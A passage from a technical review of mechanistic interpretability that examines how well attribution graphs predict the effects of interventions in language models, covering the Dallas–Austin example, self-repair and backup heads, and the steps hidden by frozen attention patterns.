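Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested a chain in which each step has an obvious meaning. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contains both direct and chained routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together promote "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say Austin" features. Another edge runs from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing Texas.

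Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had grouped and labelled the features before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

The experimenters then replaced the intermediate step. They took a group of California features from a prompt about Oakland, activated it on the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model could explain a wrong answer, but it is very unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. Some of the other replacements were places that aren't US states, and these needed stronger activations to change the answer.

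The replacement left the word "Dallas" in the prompt, so the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" remained. The inserted state outweighed that shortcut at the strengths used. But this doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through Texas, because a strong enough insertion would outweigh the shortcut even if the shortcut usually contributed most of the answer. One could measure the shortcut by suppressing the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their usual activation.

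The Dallas example shows that a large model can contain an intermediate step and that a direct route can operate beside it, but not how common such chains are. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample.

### How well the graphs predict ablations

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests that didn't depend on picking an interesting chain. On 20 prompts, they ablated (switched off) every feature in turn in the original model and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They compared this change with three possible predictors: the feature's influence on the output through paths of any length, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its activation.

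Multi-hop influence was the best predictor of what interventions do, followed by the direct edge, and activation was the worst. This is evidence that chains matter in the original model, because direct edges alone miss some of what features do. The result doesn't identify the intermediate features, though. An early feature could affect the output through different later features than the ones in the graph and still have the right total influence.

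In another test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated individual features and recorded the relative change in the activation of every later feature in the graph. The size of this change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. Few pairs had a high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

The 0.72 figure combines easy and hard cases. The patched range covered the source's own layer and the two after it, so for targets that read within the range, the direct part of the effect was almost certain to match. Only more distant targets tested knock-on effects. Because the comparison used absolute values, a feature that changed by the expected amount in the wrong direction also counted as fully correct.

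Other studies find similar or higher correlations with different units. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on the strongest cross-layer edges in graphs of 300 conversations. The edge weights agreed substantially with the measured changes in the target features' inputs, but less well in longer conversations. This fits the fact that the weights are first-order approximations, because longer conversations accumulate more of the higher-order effects that such approximations leave out.

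*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) tests whole model components instead of features. In Pythia-6.9B, the experimenters subtracted one component's output from the input to all later attention blocks or all later MLPs. They compared the resulting increase in perplexity with a score calculated from the strength of the component's connections. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. These correlations provide little evidence about chains of features, because the total damage from cutting off a component is easier to predict than the response of a single feature.

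### Errors that grow with distance

In their most demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same intervention in the local replacement model and the original model, such as changing an upstream feature or adding a random vector to the residual stream, and compared how the residual stream changed at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

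These two numbers fit together. Let $p$ be the real change, $q$ the predicted one, $r$ the ratio of their lengths and $\theta$ the angle between them. The normalised error is

$$\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{\lVert p\rVert^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta.$$

With a cosine of 0.8 and equal lengths, this gives an error of $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$, compared with 1 for predicting no change. One layer after the intervention, the replacement model gets the size of the change roughly right and its direction mostly right.

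The discrepancies compound over the following layers. The direction of the predicted change gradually becomes less accurate, while its size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. For example, if the predicted change were three times too long, the error would be $1 + 9 - 4.8 = 5.2$ even with a cosine of 0.8, compared with an error of 1 for predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause. In the original model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also increases the divisor, which limits how much the change can grow. The replacement model lacks this limit because its divisor is fixed.

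The paper concludes that its graphs predict effects a few layers away reasonably well and effects many layers away much worse. This makes it hard to use the graphs to settle how distant features influence each other. The different views of that influence hardly disagree over short distances, where the graphs are reliable. Over long distances, constrained patching confirms direct edges almost by construction, and the predictions for chains are least accurate.

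The successful case studies don't contradict this result, because they test the graph much less strictly. They change whole groups of features, mainly check whether other features go up or down, and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. These tests can succeed even when the graph is badly wrong about how strong each step is.

PLTs do about as well as CLTs at predicting how an intervention changes the model's internal states. They predict the direction of the changes with similar accuracy, and their normalised error is lower one layer after the intervention. Over several layers, errors in the largest PLT models grow slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this is because the CLT's cross-layer connections let a signal reach a distant layer through fewer approximations. Fewer approximations would improve prediction even if the original model really took the intermediate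 steps, so the test gives little reason to prefer the CLT's short paths as a description of the model.

PLT graphs have also guided interventions in a very different kind of model, the image-generating transformer FLUX.1. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained PLTs on FLUX.1 and built graphs that explain why a particular feature fires. They changed features in the first 16 blocks and let the rest of the model run normally, including 38 later blocks that the graphs don't cover. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features picked from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features picked because they fire together with the target. The people who labelled the images didn't know which intervention had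 produced each one. The features picked from the graph were evidently useful upstream causes, but they might not act through the exact chains shown.

### When other components compensate

An intervention can have less effect than a graph implies even when the graph is right. If we switch off one component, later ones may change their output and partly compensate. Researchers call this *self-repair* and first found it in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to name the person who receives an object. When they disabled the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads, now known as backup heads, took over.

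McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less. The direct contributions of most other attention layers to the output hardly changed.

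McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer, for most layers, did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would cause. One might expect more damage, because later layers that depend on the removed layer should suffer too. The model had never been trained with methods that randomly disable parts of a network, so those methods cannot have taught it to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as

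$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it was larger than the original contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of self-repair came from normalisation alone. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds,

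$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, which makes $S'$ smaller than $S$ and amplifies the contributions of the other components. Suppose the original score is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5. The score then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 lost with the head. Other self-repair came from small groups of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what a head writes and erase less when the head is gone.

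Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one: the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the signal before anyone removed it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons gradually from their normal activation ($\lambda = 1$) to the activation they would have for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$) and measured the contribution of later neurons and directions. It closely followed a straight line,

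$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part of unit $r$'s contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons. A backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line that bends upward at some point. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these reinforced the core neurons and 52 opposed them. When the core signal weakens, the opposition weakens with it, which looks like repair.

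On this account, a "repairing" component is an ordinary chain link with a negative sign, and a graph could include it if it is active on the prompt. The multi-hop influence score would still be misleading, because it ignores signs and so counts opposing effects as extra influence.

The slopes also provide some evidence for direct influence. Their size correlated at 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model, with how closely the vector that a core neuron writes matches what the later unit reads, a measure that ignores everything between the two. They can be several layers apart. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the core neurons are in layers 28 and 33, and one of the opposing neurons is in layer 38. But the match correlated about as well with the later units' ordinary contribution to the answer as with the slopes, so the correlation doesn't show that most of the effect is direct.

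Ahmad and colleagues chose their units for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood, and most of their results come from one kind of question. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair differently. After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, other components recovered 0.97 logits of the loss. Part of this came from heads that normally suppress the answer and now subtracted less, but 0.51 logits came from the remaining heads and MLPs, a contribution the study calls the backup response. The two results can both be right, because the backup response includes every component outside the removed heads and the suppressing heads, and so could contain the kind of standing opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

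Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with perhaps 30% in Rushing and Nanda's study. The two studies used different models and tasks and ablated different components, so there may be no general figure.

An important intermediate step in a chain can look unimportant when tested. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) re-examines eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the others (0.60 AUROC), but ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed identified the backups well (0.94). Removing one feature at a time may likewise show no effect for a step the model uses, because another path can replace it. Mueller recommends also activating features where they are normally inactive, since this can reveal a cause that ablation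 misses.

Newer models may be even harder to test, because in most of the model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. If we suppress a feature, the next layer may cancel less, in which case the measured effect will understate what the feature contributes.

### Why a total effect can't settle the question

A possibly simpler method is to skip the graph, switch off an early feature, and measure how far through the model the effects reach. Kendiukhov (2026) did this in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* with Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity data from individual cells. He trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, then ablated 30 features in each of four layers, including the first, using data from 200 cells.

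Each of the first-layer features significantly changed about 200 to 215 features in each of the next five layers. It still changed 58 in the last layer, 17 layers later. Early features therefore have effects throughout the model. But every layer in between could change in response, so these are total effects, which don't show whether the signal travelled directly or through a chain.

Suppose that in one network an early feature with activation 2 connects directly to a late feature with a weight of 0.7. In another, it connects to an intermediate feature with a weight of 0.5, and that feature connects to the late one with a weight of 1.4. Switching off the early feature lowers the late feature's input by 1.4 in both networks. To tell them apart, we have to hold the intermediate feature at its normal activation while switching off the early one. The late feature's input then still drops by 1.4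 in the direct network but doesn't change in the chained one.

Kendiukhov describes a chain in which a first-layer feature for the DNA damage response affects a similar feature five layers later, which then affects a cell-division feature in the last layer. Ablating the first feature also changed the last one, and he calls this a "skip connection" that bypasses the intermediate layer. The experiment doesn't support that description, because the middle feature was free to change and could have passed on the whole effect. For this chain, he used autoencoders that covered only four of the 18 layers, so he could have missed other intermediate features.

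The decline from over 200 affected features to 58 is also ambiguous. Direct signals could fade as the residual stream grows, or chains could lose some of the signal at every step. Effects don't always weaken with distance. Ablating features in layer 15 changed 279 features in layer 16 and 336 in layer 17.

Experimenters can separate the two routes by ablating the source twice, once with all the MLP outputs between source and target held at their normal values and once with those outputs allowed to change. The difference between the runs is the mediated effect. This works well for a PLT feature because it writes at only one layer. A CLT feature also writes at later layers, so the result depends on whether the experimenter treats those writes as part of the feature or as the MLPs' response to it.

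An experimenter can also hold only the suspected intermediate features fixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did this by resetting "gate" features, which removed about three-quarters of the model's detections of injected concepts. The remaining quarter could have come through direct effects, other features, or backups that took over when the gates stopped responding.

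## Steps hidden by frozen attention patterns

An edge can pass every test in the previous section and still look more direct than it is, because the graph cannot represent some intermediate steps. Attribution graphs include the information that attention heads move between tokens, but they hold fixed which tokens each head attends to. If a feature affects the output by changing where a head attends, the graph has no edge for that effect.

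In the acronym prompt, for example, the word "National" seems to have almost no influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns. Researchers still commonly freeze these patterns, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also does so in its graphs.

### Where a head looks and what it carries

A head's OV matrix, also called its *OV circuit*, determines only what the head copies. A separate set of weights, the *QK circuit* (for query and key), determines how much the head copies from each position.

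To decide where to look from position $q$, the head gives every position $k$ up to that point a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a scaling constant,

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad \alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}, \qquad \text{output}_q = \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions. With the weights $\alpha_{qk}$ frozen, $x_q$ matters only for whatever the head copies from its own position. The features at the position where the head is looking from no longer affect what it fetches from elsewhere.

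Suppose a head attends to four positions. A feature at the query position matches one at the first position, giving that position a score of 3, while the other three score 0. The first position gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or about 0.87. Without the query feature, all four score 0 and the weight falls to 0.25, so the head delivers less than a third of the original signal from the first position. A graph with frozen attention keeps the weight at 0.87 and predicts no change in that signal.

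The features hidden by freezing attention patterns can be quite different from those that stay visible. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that determine a head's attention scores needn't be the ones that matter for what it copies.

### Aunt Sally and the year 1945

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally ..." with "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues built, features on the first "Sally" have direct edges to the output and to "say Sally" features. These edges are accurate but unhelpful, because they don't explain why the attention heads attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad".

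The usual explanation is an *induction head*, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes in terms of features. At the first "Sally", an earlier head attends to the previous token and writes a feature for "the previous token was 'Aunt'". At the second "Aunt", the induction head attends to the first "Sally" because that position has this feature. Its OV circuit then turns the feature for the token "Sally" into one for predicting it as the next token.

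On this account, the model needs two heads in succession, and the first head's output determines where the second attends. The graph includes only the final copying step. Its long edge from "Sally" to the output accurately shows how the name travels, but omits the chain of earlier steps that made the head attend to "Sally", without which the name would not be copied.

The graph leaves out more when the prompt is a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features that fire on tokens following "(B)", and to the letter itself. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct date.

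Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three features that fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial. They suggested that heads at the end of the prompt attend to the option with these features and retrieve its letter, but they couldn't test this with the graph, and other mechanisms were possible. For example, the model might tag "B" and "1945" with a shared marker that lets a head attend directly to the letter.

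They found many prompts for which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless", and chose case studies where it wasn't much of a problem. Published graphs therefore underrepresent the prompts where a hidden step matters most, which makes them a poor sample for judging how often influence is direct.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the missing half. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the score then gives

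$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a'_j\,\big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,u_j\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error},$$

where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the activations of features $i$ and $j$ at the query and key positions, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ are their directions. The score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each side if the other is held fixed. Each term belongs to a pair of features, and Kamath and colleagues call the terms *QK attributions*. A query feature with activation 2 and a key feature with activation 3, connected by a weight of 0.5, add 3 to the score.

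They also need to know which heads to examine. An edge in an ordinary graph can combine billions of routes through successive heads, which makes it impractical to divide up. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and no route can pass through two heads in a row. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is then

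$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\,\alpha_h(p_s,p_t),$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their directions, $O_hV_h$ the head's OV matrix, and $\alpha_h(p_s,p_t)$ its attention between their positions. They look up the QK attributions of the heads that contribute most.

This design loses some advantages of transcoders. Effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so an edge may describe only small changes around one prompt. Because every edge spans a single layer, a signal that passes unchanged through ten layers appears as a chain of edges, as it does in the graphs of Marks and colleagues. The extended graphs can show why a head attended where it did, but they can't measure how far a feature's direct influence extends. Kamath and colleagues had tried two designs that build features for the attention layers instead, but errors accumulated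 across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

The number of terms is another problem. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions, and a 50-token prompt has 1,275 pairs of positions. Softmax also complicates the explanation, because a high score produces a large attention weight only if competing positions score lower. A full explanation of why a head attended to "Sally" may need to include what kept the scores of other words low, and Kamath and colleagues have to search for such inhibitory effects by hand.

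### The two examples with attention included

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carries the name to the last position. These heads seem to combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to names of aunts or uncles. So they match more loosely than in the textbook account, where the head attends to whatever followed the same word before.

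The earlier step also appears at the first "Sally", where features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". The heads where this happens copy "Aunt" to "Sally".

To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the important heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence for the hidden step, because the intervention changed where the heads attended but not what they could copy. They had to alter roughly 3–10% of the heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the others. They suspect that other heads normally compensate, as in the Hydra effect.

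In the multiple-choice example, the heads that fetch the answer respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. The query-side bias makes them attend more to correct answers in any context, and this effect is stronger when there are signs that the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

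How the model identified 1945 as the right answer is still only partly clear. The "correct answer" features seem to get some of their input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for "end of World War II" in the question. Error nodes obscure the rest of the input that comes from other tokens.

### When an effect needs two features

The strength of a multi-hop path is the product of its edge weights. This works if each feature on the path acts on the next, but in an attention match neither feature acts on the other. In the example with a score of 3, removing either feature removes all 3, so the two effects add up to 6, twice what the pair contributes. Attributing half the score to each feature would make the total correct but wrongly imply that removing one leaves half the score.

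Adding the attention score to the graph as a node, with an edge from the query feature, would make the strength of one path depend on another, because the edge's weight would be proportional to the key feature's activation. The effect on the output also depends on what the head copies. To say "Sally", Haiku needs features that match at the two positions and the name itself for the head to copy.

Several pairs can contribute to the same score. In a version of the prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features on the query side match "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The cross terms are weak. With invented numbers, the pattern looks like this:

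| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4 | 0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 4 |

If all four entries were 2 instead, each feature would have the same total, and removing any one feature would still lower the score by 4. But removing both the query feature for "Mary" and the key feature for an aunt's name would lower the score from 8 to 0 in the first case and only to 2 in the second. Neither a ranking of individual features nor an experiment that removes one feature at a time can distinguish the two cases.

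Attention matches can also make a computation shorter than a graph with frozen attention would suggest. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. Each set turns general features of the noun into a different verdict. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

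With attention frozen, the parallelogram constraint would require an extra MLP feature to detect whether the colour and the fruit go together. The attention heads compare the two in one step. Restoring attention to the graph may therefore add links to some chains and make links in others unnecessary.

### Sparse versions of attention

Some researchers replace attention layers with sparse ones, much as transcoders replace MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement called Lorsa. For Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at each token. Each Lorsa head writes in only one direction. One head handles induction for the word "you". Its attention depends mainly on matches such as "thank" at the current position and "previous token was 'thank'"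 at an earlier "you". Two heads in the original model share this behaviour almost equally.

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe public graphs that combine Lorsa heads with transcoder features for Qwen3-1.7B. Selecting an attention node shows the query and key features that contributed most to it, individually and in pairs.

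Adding attention nodes almost inevitably lengthens the measured paths. Only attention can move information between positions, so every path from an earlier token to the output must pass through at least one attention node and gain at least one edge. If all the influence came from earlier tokens and nothing else changed, the average path length in cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs would rise from 2.3 edges to at least 3.3, only because the new graph counts a step that the old one included inside an edge. Nobody seems to have published a measured average for graphs with attention nodes.

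In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic added features for attention outputs to CLT graphs. They found these extra nodes only moderately useful, because one could often guess them from the original graph. The added features also don't explain why a head attends where it does.

The boundaries between attention steps are also uncertain. In a different experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained attention features that could each use a weighted combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, two to four times as many features had to be active for the same accuracy. A dictionary trained on two attention layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. If one attention feature can span several heads and layers, the number of attention steps in a path depends on the dictionary, as the number of MLP steps does.

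Another approach is to make the model's own attention sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to use as few connections between tokens as possible while keeping its prediction loss nearly constant. Only 0.22% of the connections remained active. They then trained CLTs on both the original and the sparse model. In the sparse model, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs accounted for 90% of a typical edge.

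On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the output "small". Five heads carry 80% of that connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the ordinary one. All five read at "large" and write at the last token in parallel, so the connection is a single hop. Features for "opposite" help determine where the heads attend, but they do not appear on that path. Fine-tuning may also have reorganised the sparse model's computation, so the ordinary GPT-2 may not work the same way.

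In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace attention in the original model rather than a replacement. For each head that matters, they find a small set of earlier contributions whose removal would push its attention below a threshold, then repeat the search for the heads that made those contributions. They recalculate the softmax after each removal, which accounts for competition between positions.

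In GPT-2, this reveals a chain of steps behind what would otherwise look like a direct copy. The prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head writes the same signal at "to". A later head attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the signals match, and copies the name. When the names are in the other order, the same head uses different signals.

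The method also finds a hidden step in the Dallas prompt, this time in Gemma 2 2B. The MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at the last word that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas" for geographic associations, and the head retrieves "Austin". A graph with frozen attention would leave out the MLP's effect on where the head attends. Franco and colleagues don't mention a separate step for Texas, but their method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write its signal, so their account could also be missing an earlier step.
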